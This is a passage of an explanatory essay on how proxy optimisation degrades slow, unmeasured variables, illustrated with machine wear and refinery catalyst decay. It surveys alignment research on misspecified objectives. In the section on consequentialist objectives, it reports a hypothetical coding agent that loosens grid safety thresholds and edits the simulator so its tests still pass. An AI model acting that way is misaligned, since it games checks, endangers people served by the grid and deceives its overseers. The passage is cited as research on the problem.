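# How optimising industrial output degrades what is not measured, and why the damage appears late

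## How optimising output can use up something nobody measures

Industrial optimisation means adjusting a process to improve a measured result, usually output, yield or cost. For example, refinery operators raise a reactor's temperature, owners of grid batteries charge and discharge them more times a day, and farmers spread more nitrogen. The measured result also depends on things that people measure less often, or never, such as the catalyst's activity, the battery's capacity and the soil's acidity. Because these change slowly, an operator can raise this year's output by using up part of what later output needs, and this year's accounts will include the gain but not the loss.

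An *optimiser* is a person, organisation or algorithm that adjusts a process to raise a score. It can be a manager on a production bonus, a company under a cost target, or control software that resets valves every minute. The score is a *proxy objective*, a measured quantity that stands in for everything the owner of the process wants. People rely on proxies because the full list of what they want is long and parts of it are costly to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Its examples of proxies include test scores for education and step counts for health.

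### Fast and slow variables

The terms for the industrial version of the problem come from ecology. *Hares and Tortoises* (Carpenter and Turner, 2000) discusses how fast and slow variables interact. A *fast variable* responds to decisions within minutes to months, and is usually what people report, such as a catch, a harvest or a day's production. A *slow variable* changes over months to decades and determines how the fast variables can behave. In a lake, for example, the amount of algae this summer is a fast variable and the amount of phosphorus in the mud is a slow one.

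Ecologists have not always used the terms consistently. Walker, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Drivers, "Slow" Variables, "Fast" Variables, Shocks, and Resilience*, traced the confusion to three sources: unclear definitions of the system, unclear definitions of the role people play in it, and mixing up variables with drivers. The same confusion can arise in a factory. A driver usually means an outside influence that the process does not alter. The price of crude oil may drift for decades, but it is a driver for a refinery because running a reactor hotter does not change it. Catalyst activity is a variable inside the system because it responds to how people run the refinery. Whether a variable counts as slow also depends on who is deciding. A catalyst that lasts two years changes slowly for a shift supervisor but fairly quickly for a pension fund that owns shares in the refinery.

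A slow variable often has little effect until it reaches a *threshold*, a value beyond which output or safety changes sharply. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Principle 3 Manage slow variables and feedbacks*, a summary of resilience research, describes how a change in a slow variable can push an ecosystem past a threshold into a different regime, where different feedbacks dominate. The *margin* is the distance between the slow variable's present value and the value at which the process fails or output falls. Operators can use up margin without any visible effect on output, particularly if they practise *compensation*, an adjustment that hides the slow variable's decline by keeping output steady. For example, they may raise the temperature to offset an ageing catalyst.

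The advice that follows from this is to watch the slow variables, but the Stockholm Resilience Centre acknowledges that identifying and managing the important ones is often difficult in practice. It suggests maintaining certain regulating services of an ecosystem as a proxy for managing those variables, though this proxy may have gaps too.

### What one unit of the slow variable is worth

Let x stand for the slow variable, with higher values better, and u for the rate at which somebody runs the process. Then

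dx/dt = recovery(x) − damage(u).

The slow variable recovers at a rate that depends on its own state, and degrades at a rate that depends on how hard the process runs. Recovery may be substantial for a fishery or a soil, but a bearing does not recover at all.

The owner wants the largest total profit over the whole period of operation. Economists treat this as a problem in optimal control. Texas A&M's *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2023) describes such a problem as maximising a payoff summed over time, where the payoff at each moment depends on a state variable and a choice variable. This is difficult because today's choice affects both today's profit and the state the owner starts from on every later day.

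One might suppose that only a very far-sighted manager could get this right. Border, in *Introduction to Capital Theory*, explains why that is not so, using a firm that must decide how much to invest in its capital stock. There is a price for capital at each instant, and a manager who knows the price need only choose the investment that maximises a fairly simple expression, the Hamiltonian, at that instant. The price carries the whole trade-off between present and future. For a process with a slow variable, the corresponding expression is

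profit(u) + λ × [recovery(x) − damage(u)],

where λ is the *shadow price*: the future value lost when one more unit of the slow variable goes now. The recovery term does not contain u, so it has no bearing on the choice of rate. The right decision at each moment is the u that maximises

profit(u) − λ × damage(u).

At that rate, the last bit of extra profit equals the value of the extra damage. The shadow price, which no market quotes, is the discounted sum of every later effect that one more unit of x would have on the owner's objective, including any repair or replacement it would postpone. It rises when the owner gives the future more weight and falls when x recovers quickly by itself.

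Now suppose the optimiser maximises a proxy that includes output but omits x. This removes the damage term, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero. The optimiser then raises u until output stops improving or it reaches a physical limit. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because raising u improves the proxy for as long as it increases output.

Pricing can also fail near a threshold, because a price measures the value of a small change, and there a small change in x can have a large effect. Marginal profit may then equal marginal damage at several different rates, some of them bad, so the owner has to compare whole courses of action or impose a hard limit on x.

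### A machine run ten per cent faster

A hypothetical machine running at rate u earns 100u a month and uses up u⁵/60 of its life each month. The fifth power makes wear grow much faster than output. A replacement costs 1,500 and takes no time to install, and there is no interest. At u = 1 the machine lasts 60 months, so replacement costs an average of 25 a month and the owner nets 75.

A machine's whole life costs 1,500, so the shadow price of life is 1,500 per machine. The expression to maximise is therefore 100u − 1,500 × u⁵/60, or 100u − 25u⁵. It is largest when u⁴ = 0.8, which gives a rate u of about 0.946.

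| Rate u | Earnings a month | Life in months | Replacement cost a month | Net a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.946 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 18.9 | 75.7 |
| 1.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 1.1 | 110.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 69.7 |
| 1.2 | 120.0 | 24.1 | 62.2 | 57.8 |

An operator who moves from 1.0 to 1.1 raises the score by 10 per cent and lowers what the owner really gets by 7 per cent. A review after twelve months shows only the higher earnings, 1,320 instead of 1,200. But the machine has lost 32 per cent of its life in that year instead of 20. At the shadow price, the extra 12 per cent of its life is worth 183, so the apparent gain of 120 is a loss of 63.

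Measuring the wear would reveal this during the first year. Wear is a *leading indicator*, one that changes before output falls or equipment fails. The replacement bill in month 38 is a *lagging indicator*, one that changes only after the harm has occurred. Comparing cash can mislead even over five years, unless the comparison also includes the value of what is left of each machine. Suppose both owners start with a machine already paid for, and the careful owner has just bought a second one when the five years end. The careful owner then has 4,500 in cash and the hasty owner has 5,100. But the hasty owner's second machine has already used up 61 per cent of its life, and that lost life is worth 916, which is more than the hasty owner's 600 lead in cash.

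Output is still a reasonable thing to score. Between u = 0.5 and u = 0.9, output and net income rise together, and a consultant with data from that range would report a strong correlation. The correlation is real, but it is very weak evidence about what happens at u = 1.1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause civilisational failure, makes the general point that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target, in data from ordinary conditions, does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It also notes that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce what people care about. For this machine, pushing harder on output helps the owner up to u = 0.946.

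### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how much damage can result when a score leaves something out, using a model in which a human sets an objective and a robot pursues it. By "robot" they mean any AI agent, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being artificial.

The model describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, called attributes. The human's utility U is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises strictly with every attribute, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. It then moves the world step by step through possible states towards the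 highest attainable value of the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, since the other two are hard to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

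By Theorem 1, if the optimiser converges on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some room, because the constraint rises with every attribute. The optimiser could use that room to raise an attribute that the proxy does contain. The new state would be possible and score higher, so the optimiser would not have converged.

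The optimiser in this proof reduces the omitted attribute because its objective doesn't penalise this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. If zero is the floor for all four attributes in the content example, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. An optimiser that reduces diversity and well-being to zero and increases the other two equally ends with about 7.1 of each of those two, a total of 14.1. Whether that is worse than before depends on the starting total.

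Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the final state is sure to be bad. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy ends with utility no higher than any chosen level, provided the floor of any given omitted attribute is low enough for that level. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some proxy and some path.

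The argument for the first direction resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among the possible states that are good enough. From that state, the optimiser can lower the omitted attribute, if that attribute is above its floor, and raise a scored one. The resulting state scores higher than every state that is good enough, so an optimiser that keeps raising the proxy score must leave the set of good-enough states.

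Diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness, given some regularity conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of constraint used in raising it. Compactness follows if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, U and C are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of constraint. The diminishing returns this requires are common in industry.

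The floor is a more serious restriction because it limits the loss. The invented machine cannot have less than zero life left, and reaching zero costs only 1,500. The possible loss is much greater if the omitted attribute is the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall. Theorem 2 therefore matters most for slow variables whose exhaustion costs far more than a spare part.

The model has no delay. Its variable t marks the progress of the optimisation, and true utility falls as soon as an omitted attribute does. It includes no stock that wears down under a steady load, and no recovery. The scored attributes also do not depend on the omitted ones, so the robot can reduce an omitted attribute to its minimum without lowering its own score. In a refinery, by contrast, a dead catalyst eventually stops the scored output. The theorems show that optimising an incomplete score can do great harm, but they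 do not explain why the harm would take ten years to appear.

The remedies also look better in the model than they would in a plant, because the model has no delay. One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. In a plant, this would mean raising output only in ways that leave the slow variables unchanged, and somebody would have to know what all of them are. The other remedy is to let the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before the first revision, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only in exchange for something that counts in the proxy. Utility then rises if the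 proxy always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the robot does not change the world much between revisions. But the human in the model sees the complete state at every revision, while plant owners may get a reading of the slow variable only once in several years.

### Putting the missing variable into the score

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the natural response, adding the slow variable to the score, helps less than one would hope unless the variable is given the right weight.

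Neth objected that the earlier model considers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely, whereas a proxy might count all of them in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection by studying "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute the human cares about and differ only in how much of one attribute makes up for losing another. If the set of possible states is bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy leaves human value at or below a given level exactly when there is a state that bad on the frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, and some weighting of the two leads it to sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

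The weight on a slow variable is its shadow price. For the invented machine, an owner who prices the machine's life at 750 instead of 1,500 will choose a rate of about 1.12 and net 67.5 a month, 8.2 below the best. An owner who prices it at 3,000 will choose a rate of about 0.80 and net 71.6 a month, 4.1 below the best. Both errors lose much less than ignoring the machine's life, and in this example halving the price loses twice as much as doubling it.

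The same paper also proves that an agent can have catastrophic values even if its trainers can guarantee that those values differ noticeably from human values in only a tiny fraction of states. The proof, which covers continuous value functions on a bounded world, takes the human value function and adds a spike at its worst state. The spike is so narrow that testing hardly ever samples it, but an optimiser will seek out that state. In a railway junction with four switch settings, for example, an agent can agree with the humans about three and still rank the setting that causes a collision highest. Cross and colleagues say that these are existence proofs, that the spiked function is not a natural one, and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce it. The result is therefore weak evidence about real plants, but it is a good reason not to infer safety at the edge of the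 operating range from good behaviour in the middle.

It is also a mistake to reward the slow variable for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step towards something else, and a terminal goal, which yields a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward stays low. If the proxy gives even M/20 for the instrumental goal, the agent does best by stopping there and collecting M/20 forever. The industrial counterpart would be a monthly bonus for the life remaining in a machine. If the bonus is big enough, running the machine very slowly becomes the most profitable choice. Charging for damage as it occurs, at the shadow price, avoids this because the charge can only reduce the machine's earnings.

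Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective would have to contain. They consider objectives that reward outcomes, whatever actions lead to them, and an agent that knows its environment thoroughly. They prove a lower bound on the number of bits the proxy must carry about the designer's true preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

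Here p is the average probability, across environments, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that average is highest. D measures the distance between the level of performance that counts as safe and the level that results from competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. When no single outcome is likely to be attainable, the designer must in effect supply a long list of acceptable alternatives, and the bound becomes very large.

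Their example involves something close to an industrial margin. A coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The case is hypothetical and uses no data from a real grid.

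The bound assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of all others, so that knowing one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes. The assumption still suits some processes poorly. A reactor at 381 degrees is very like one at 380, and an engineer can learn a lot about one from the other. The bound seems more relevant to an agent that can rewrite code than to one that adjusts a temperature setting.

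Their second result is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, will beat an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The same is true of the machine, where output is the score. Pushing output up modestly benefits the owner, but pushing it hard does not.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats alignment as how far the objective used to train a system differs from its designers' real objective. It replaces the single proxy with a family of proxies, each with its own acceptable loss, trains the system on some of them, and tests whether it also succeeds on the others. A plant could test its own score in a similar way by optimising output subject to limits on some measures of wear and keeping other measures out of the score as a check, though this would only reveal damage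 to things somebody had thought to measure.

### Three faults that look alike

If the owner finds the machine running well above 0.946, the score may omit the cost of replacement, the operator may be planning over too short a period, or the operator may misunderstand how wear depends on speed. These problems look the same on the shop floor, but each needs a different fix.

If the score measures only output, the best-scoring rate is the highest the motor can withstand. The operator may know that the machine is wearing out, and may say so, but the score doesn't reward slowing down.

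A manager whose score does subtract replacement bills, and who understands the wear exactly, still has reason to wear the machine out if they will move to another post in twelve months. Their best rate is about 1.38, at which the machine fails just as the year ends. The year brings in 1,656 with no replacement bill, and the successor inherits scrap. If every successor does the same, the owner nets 13 a month. The fault lies in the difference between the manager's horizon and the owner's, not in the short horizon itself, since an owner who really intends to close the plant in twelve months should run the machine at 1.38 too.

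Finally, an operator might count the replacement cost and plan decades ahead, but believe that wear grows with the cube of the rate, as u³/60, when it really grows with the fifth power. This operator would choose a rate of about 1.15, expecting the machine to last 39 months and net 77 a month. It would actually last 29 months and net 64 a month.

Adding the replacement bill to the score would correct the operator who pursued output alone, but not the manager with twelve months to go, whose score already includes the bill. A longer review period would change that manager's behaviour but would not correct the believer in the cube law. Better measurements of wear would help only the believer. Real plants may well have all of these faults. If so, fixing one can leave the machine running as fast as before, and people may conclude that the fix was useless.

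Surprise helps tell them apart. The person who believed the cube law expected the machine to last 39 months and is astonished when it fails in month 30. The manager with the short horizon predicted the date of failure quite accurately. An operator scored only on output may never have needed to forecast the machine's life.

The theoretical papers deal mostly with errors in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an omitted value, and Cross and colleagues study both values that diverge from human ones and wrong rates of exchange between attributes. Marklund and colleagues give their agent full knowledge of how its environment behaves, so only its objective can be wrong. Focusing on the objective simplifies the mathematics, but none of these papers deals much with an operator who is simply mistaken about corrosion.

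An optimiser with a long horizon and a correct model will protect a slow variable x only to the extent that x affects its own score. The shadow price it uses in its decisions is the sum of the later effects of x on that score, so it will be careful with x if the score depends heavily on it. If a replacement machine cost 300 instead of 1,500, the best rate would rise to about 1.41, and a patient, well-informed owner would be right to wear out a machine every eleven months. If the score never depends on x, the shadow price is zero however far ahead the optimiser looks. A farmer who expects to work the same fields for forty years has a reason to keep the soil fertile, because the yields depend on it. Planning for eighty years would not give the same farmer a reason to protect the river downstream, because the farm's accounts don't include it.

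## Catalyst life in refinery reactors

A hydrotreater is a refinery reactor that removes sulfur from oil. Oil and hydrogen flow through a bed of catalyst pellets, which usually contain sulfides of molybdenum with cobalt or nickel. The hydrogen reacts with the sulfur on the surface of the pellets to form hydrogen sulfide, a gas that downstream equipment separates from the oil. The bed normally stays in place for years because operators must shut the reactor down to replace it.

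Refinery staff constantly measure the product's sulfur content, which is a fast variable. The slow variable is the catalyst's activity, which *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration* (Argyle and Bartholomew, 2015) defines as the reaction rate at a given time relative to the initial rate. At an activity of 0.5, the catalyst works half as fast as it did when fresh, at the same temperature and with the same feed. Operators have to infer activity because no instrument in the reactor measures it.

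### Coke, metals and heat

Coke is a carbon-rich solid that hydrocarbons leave on the catalyst, where it covers active sites and blocks pores. Argyle and Bartholomew describe how it develops during the desulfurisation of residue, the heaviest part of crude oil. Early in the run, aromatic molecules and asphaltenes (very large hydrocarbon molecules) stick to the catalyst, but they can come off. After a long time at high temperature, aromatic deposits condense into a hardened, crystalline coke that severely reduces the catalyst's activity.

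Crude oil contains nickel and vanadium, almost all of it in the heavier fractions, and both metals poison hydrotreating catalysts. *Influence of process conditions and catalyst properties on catalyst deactivation during hydroprocessing*, a study from the Kuwait Institute for Scientific Research, reports that higher temperature increased both coke and metal deposits on catalysts treating a Kuwaiti residue. Higher pressure reduced the coke but increased the vanadium, so an operator who raises the pressure to protect the catalyst from coke may make vanadium build up faster.

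Heat can also damage a catalyst directly through sintering, in which small particles of active material merge and lose surface area. The rate rises exponentially with temperature, and the damage is hard to reverse. Argyle and Bartholomew report that sintering typically occurs above 500 °C. The reactor in the example below runs at 350 to 400 °C, so sintering probably matters more during upsets than in steady running.

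After the run, specialist firms can restore some of the lost activity by burning off the coke and treating the catalyst chemically. An article promoting one such product in the trade magazine PTQ (2022) describes a European diesel unit where treated catalyst performed as well as the fresh load before it. During the run, though, lost activity mostly does not return.

### How a rising temperature hides the loss

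Hu, Powell and colleagues (2001), in *Steady state simulator to monitor treater performance*, describe how hydrotreaters are usually run. The operators have a target for sulfur removal and raise the reactor temperature to make up for lost catalyst activity. When the product's sulfur content creeps up, an operator or an automatic controller makes the reactor slightly hotter, which speeds up the reaction and returns the sulfur content to target. They repeat this throughout the run.

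The size of each adjustment follows from the way reaction rates depend on temperature. The rate constant is

k(T) = A × exp(−E/RT),

where T is the absolute temperature, E the activation energy (a measure of how strongly the reaction responds to heat), R the gas constant and A a constant. With the same feed at the same flow, sulfur removal stays constant if k(T) × activity stays constant. A fresh catalyst has an activity of 1 and starts at temperature T₀, so

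exp(−E/RT) × activity = exp(−E/RT₀).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

1/T = 1/T₀ + (R/E) × ln(activity).

For example, E might be 120 kJ/mol, with a starting temperature of 350 °C and a limit of 400 °C, perhaps set by the heater or the reactor's steel.

| Activity left | Temperature needed | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 350 °C | 0 |
| 75% | 358 °C | 8 °C |
| 50% | 369 °C | 19 °C |
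| 25% | 390 °C | 40 °C |
| 18% | 400 °C | 50 °C |

The product is the same in every row, so a manager who sees only flow and sulfur content will notice nothing until the catalyst has lost 82 per cent of its activity and the unit can no longer meet its specification. The temperature rises as the catalyst loses activity, but this is easy to overlook at first, because losing a quarter of the activity raises it by only 8 °C.

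### Why the decline may accelerate

Compensation can also speed up the decline it hides, since a hotter catalyst cokes faster. Thérien (1971), in *Optimization by Distributed Control of Reactors with Decaying Catalyst*, used a decay law that makes it possible to work out by how much:

d(activity)/dt = −k_d(T) × activityᵐ.

The decay constant k_d depends on temperature in the same way as k, but with its own activation energy, E_d. The exponent m, called the order of decay, sets how much the loss slows as there is less activity left to lose. If the operator holds k(T) × activity constant, k(T) must grow in proportion to 1/activity, and k_d therefore grows in proportion to activity raised to the power −E_d/E. Substituting this gives

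d(activity)/dt = −k_d(T₀) × activity^(m − E_d/E).

The corresponding rate of temperature rise is

dT/dt = (RT²/E) × k_d(T₀) × activity^(m − 1 − E_d/E).

The T² factor grows by only about a sixth between 350 and 400 °C, so the exponent matters most. The temperature climbs faster and faster if m is less than 1 + E_d/E, and at a nearly steady rate if m equals that value. The model therefore often produces accelerating decline, but not always.

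Published values of m vary widely. Thérien reports that Szépe and Levenspiel found values close to 3 for cracking catalysts, while studies of sintering found about 4 for a silica-alumina catalyst and 2 for a platinum reforming catalyst. These were not hydrotreating catalysts, so the values don't show which pattern a particular hydrotreater will follow.

In the example, suppose E_d is also 120 kJ/mol and the catalyst initially loses 3 per cent of its activity a month. The table compares two values of m.

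| Month | Temperature if m = 1 | Temperature if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 355.4 °C | 354.9 °C |
| 12 | 362.2 °C | 359.8 °C |
| 24 | 386.2 °C | 370.0 °C |
| Month when the unit reaches 400 °C | 27 | 57 |

After six months the two runs differ by half a degree, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise, yet one will last twice as long as the other. At month 12, a planner who assumes that the temperature will keep rising at its average rate so far will expect the faster-ageing run to last 49 months, but it will last 27. The same method works quite well for the other run, giving an estimate of 61 months when the actual life is 57.

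Hu and colleagues say that a hydrotreater running under ideal, constant conditions would show a linear rise, which resembles the m = 2 case. A straight line is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a planner should check it against each new month's slope.

### What shortens a run

A stricter sulfur limit, a poorer feed and a higher throughput each require a hotter reactor, and Hu and colleagues say that each will make the catalyst deactivate faster and shorten the run. If throughput rises by 10 per cent, for example, each barrel spends less time in contact with the catalyst, so the reactor in the illustration must start 2.6 °C hotter. With m = 1, it then reaches its limit after 24.3 months instead of 27.4.

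Removing more sulfur from the oil than necessary also shortens catalyst life. If the rate of sulfur removal is proportional to the sulfur remaining, reducing it from 10,000 parts per million to 5 takes 10 per cent more reaction than reducing it to 10. An operator who aims for 5 to stay safely below a limit of 10 loses the same three months of catalyst life and sells no more oil.

Layton (2025), in *Maximise utilisation of high-activity hydrotreating catalysts*, reports that the temperature required in some commercial units has risen by more than 1 °C a month, a rate that can shorten runs by several months. He attributes faster deactivation to heavier crudes and to more cracked stocks, which are oils made in other refinery units by breaking up larger molecules. Contaminants can deactivate a catalyst much faster. In an answer published by AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, a catalyst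 supplier describes a diesel unit that needed an unplanned shutdown and fresh catalyst within several months of starting up. The supplier found phosphorus in the spent catalyst, and estimates that 1 per cent phosphorus by weight reduces activity by about 10 °F (5.6 °C).

*New catalyst, improved presulfiding result in 4 + year hydrotreater run* (Gorra, Scribano and colleagues, 1993) describes an Italian unit whose runs had been getting shorter. After the refiner changed the equipment, the catalyst and the way it operated the unit, a run lasted more than four years. Because all three changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

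Hydrogen has a large effect because it limits coke formation. In AFPM's *Question 40*, from a 2013 panel, Brian Watkins of the catalyst supplier Advanced Refining Technologies gave estimates for a diesel hydrotreater with an inlet pressure of 760 psig (about 52 bar) and 1,500 standard cubic feet of recycled gas per barrel. Cutting the recycled gas to 800 cubic feet lowered the hydrogen pressure at the outlet about as much as using 90 per cent pure hydrogen with the full gas flow. But the run was seven months shorter than with the less pure hydrogen, and the reactor had to start 10 °F hotter. With less gas to dilute it, hydrogen sulfide built up at the outlet and slowed the catalyst. An engineer who tracked only hydrogen pressure would have expected the two cases to perform about equally.

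At the same event, a Chevron engineer asked whether fouling could "fall off a cliff" at very low hydrogen pressure, and how to find that point beforehand. A refiner on the panel replied that he hadn't yet worked it out, and that when he keeps asking catalyst vendors, they say, "It is complicated." Refiners thus suspect a threshold but have no agreed method for locating it.

### Normalised bed temperature

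The reactor's temperature would be a good guide to the catalyst's condition if operators didn't keep changing the feed and flow, which also affect the temperature they need. To correct for these changes, engineers first calculate the weighted average bed temperature (WABT), which weights each reading in the reactor by the amount of catalyst it represents. They then *normalise* the WABT by estimating what it would have been with a standard feed, flow and product.

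For a simple reaction whose rate is proportional to the sulfur remaining, the required k(T) × activity is proportional to

S = flow × ln(sulfur in / sulfur out).

If S_std is the value under standard conditions, the normalised temperature is given by

1/T_norm = 1/T − (R/E) × ln(S_std/S).

The activity cancels out, so the engineer can calculate a normalised temperature without knowing the activity. Suppose the catalyst has lost half its activity, so the reactor in the example needs 369 °C. If the operator cuts the flow by a fifth, the reactor needs only 363 °C. The actual temperature has fallen by 6 °C, as if the catalyst had recovered, but the normalised temperature is still 369 °C.

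*Model for naphtha reforming catalyst tested*, in Oil & Gas Journal, describes a similar case in a naphtha reformer, a unit that makes high-octane petrol components. After day 170 the operators reduced the feed rate and the octane so the catalyst would last the planned run. The actual temperature fell while the normalised temperature kept rising. Elsewhere in the article, a plot of actual temperature looks like a straight line, but the normalised temperature rises slowly until day 70, quickly until day 140 and slowly again after that. A planner who saw only the actual temperature would have missed the 70 days of rapid ageing.

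The correction depends on the model behind it. If the engineer in the example used 100 kJ/mol for the activation energy instead of 120, the normalised temperature after the cut in flow would be 1.3 °C too high, equivalent to about three weeks of ageing in the m = 1 run. Errors in describing the feed may be larger, because total sulfur doesn't show how much of the sulfur is in slow-reacting compounds. If a new crude contains more of these compounds, the catalyst may seem to have aged suddenly.

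Averaging causes another error. Hydrotreating gives off heat, so the outlet of a bed is hotter than the inlet, and the reaction speeds up more than proportionally with temperature. In the example, a bed with one half at 350 °C and the other at 390 °C averages 370 °C but removes as much sulfur as a bed at a uniform 376 °C. If the temperature difference between inlet and outlet changes during the run, the average can drift even if catalyst activity stays the same. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kinetic EIT is best method for determining catalyst bed temperatures* argues for using an equivalent temperature based on reaction rates instead. The article concerns Syncrude, a company with about 680 tonnes of catalyst in five hydrotreaters, so small errors in judging the catalyst's condition could be expensive.

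An average can also hide local damage. Koyama, Nagai and colleagues report that a hot spot formed in a residue hydrotreater at the Mizushima refinery in Japan within two months because liquid was flowing unevenly through the bed. They used the spread of the temperature readings as an index of the problem. A refinery that records both the normalised average and the spread is more likely to notice that part of the bed is failing while the rest compensates.

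### Catalyst is there to be used up

A refiner could object that none of this is harmful, because catalyst is a consumable, like brake pads, and any activity left in it at the end of a run is wasted money. Sergio Robledo made much the same case in AFPM's panel answer. Although his company, Haldor Topsøe, makes and sells catalyst, the arithmetic supports his view that a refiner should run the unit for the highest profit, which isn't necessarily the longest run.

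If each catalyst change stops the unit for a month, running 10 per cent faster in the earlier m = 1 example shortens the run by three months, but the refinery still treats about 9.5 per cent more oil per month, counting the stoppages. With a constant profit per barrel, the faster rate is more profitable unless new catalyst costs more than about 22 months of the unit's normal profit. If the refinery can sell the extra product and change the catalyst whenever it likes, using the catalyst up faster is the right decision.

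Optimal control theory also partly supports ordinary practice. In *Optimization of a Tubular Reactor for Parallel Reactions with Catalyst Decay*, Rowbottom (1970) asked which temperatures over a fixed period earn the most from a reactor that makes one wanted and one unwanted product. When both reactions respond equally to heat, and decay responds at least as strongly, the best policy raises the temperature to keep the outlet concentration constant. The shadow price of catalyst activity falls to zero at the end of the period if any activity is left, because nobody will use it, and the best policy finishes at the highest temperature allowed.

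So an operator who raises the temperature to keep quality constant may be doing what a perfectly informed planner would do, though that depends on the details. Thérien recounts a series of studies of a reactor with the same temperature throughout. Szépe (1966) fixed both the length of the run and the activity left at the end. Chou, Ray and Aris (1967) let the length vary but required a minimum conversion (the share of the feed that reacts). A year later, Ogunye and Ray showed that the simple policies from the 1967 study weren't optimal. Crowe (1969) fixed the length, limited only the temperature, and compared how each way of stating the problem had affected the answer. A later McMaster University thesis, *Optimal Temperature and Catalyst Renewal Policies*, made the length of the run part of the decision and subtracted the costs of regeneration and fresh catalyst from the profit.

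In *Optimal Inlet Temperature Profile Strategies for Decaying Fixed Bed Reactor*, Ghodasara and Smith simulated a reactor that turns methanol into olefins, which are raw materials for plastics, over about five hours. At two constant temperatures, olefins averaged 15.2 and 15.5 per cent of the product. Optimising the temperature over the whole run raised the average to 19.9 per cent. Contrary to common practice, the optimised run started hot and cooled as the catalyst aged.

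The result shows how much planning over the whole run can be worth, but it doesn't mean that hydrotreater operators should cool their reactors. The olefins in the simulation can react further to form gasoline, and the rate of coking depends on the mixture in the reactor, whereas Rowbottom assumed that decay depended only on temperature and activity. The optimiser may also have failed to find the best profile. When Ghodasara and Smith allowed only rising temperatures, it returned a constant temperature with an average yield of 15.4 per cent, yet they also report a rising profile that held the yield at 16 per cent. Unless the two simulations differed in some other way, the optimiser missed a better answer. They also acknowledge that a varying yield makes the separation equipment downstream harder to run, which is one reason refiners prefer constant output.

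Operators have less freedom with a hydrotreater than with these reactors because the sulfur limit fixes how much reaction it must achieve. They can still choose how much oil to treat, which feeds to accept, how much hydrogen to supply and how far below the sulfur limit to aim. These choices can cause a hidden loss when the refinery can't move the date of the next catalyst change. Robledo made an exception for this case, saying that if the hydrotreater has to shut down together with a more profitable unit, its catalyst needs to last until then.

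Suppose the shared shutdown is due in month 27.4, when the m = 1 run would end at the normal rate. A manager runs the unit 10 per cent faster for the first year and reports a gain equal to 1.2 months of normal output. At the end of that year, the catalyst has 60 per cent of its activity left, compared with 64 per cent at the normal rate. To reach the shutdown, the unit must run about 6 per cent below its normal rate for the remaining 15 months, which loses almost 0.9 months of normal output. The net gain is about a third of a month, rather than the 1.2 months reported.

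That is still a gain, and a refinery that expected the slower months could plan for them. If nobody slows the unit down, the catalyst reaches its temperature limit three months before the shutdown. The unit will then have treated slightly less oil than it would have at the normal rate, and the more profitable unit must stop early or manage without it. The first year's extra output was planned consumption if somebody had compared the catalyst's remaining activity with the time left before the shutdown, and a hidden loss if nobody had. Spreading the price of the catalyst evenly over the planned months, as an accountant might, gives no warning, because the charge is the same however fast the catalyst loses activity. A charge based on the monthly rise in normalised temperature would have shown the faster ageing in the first year.

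## Battery life in electricity trading

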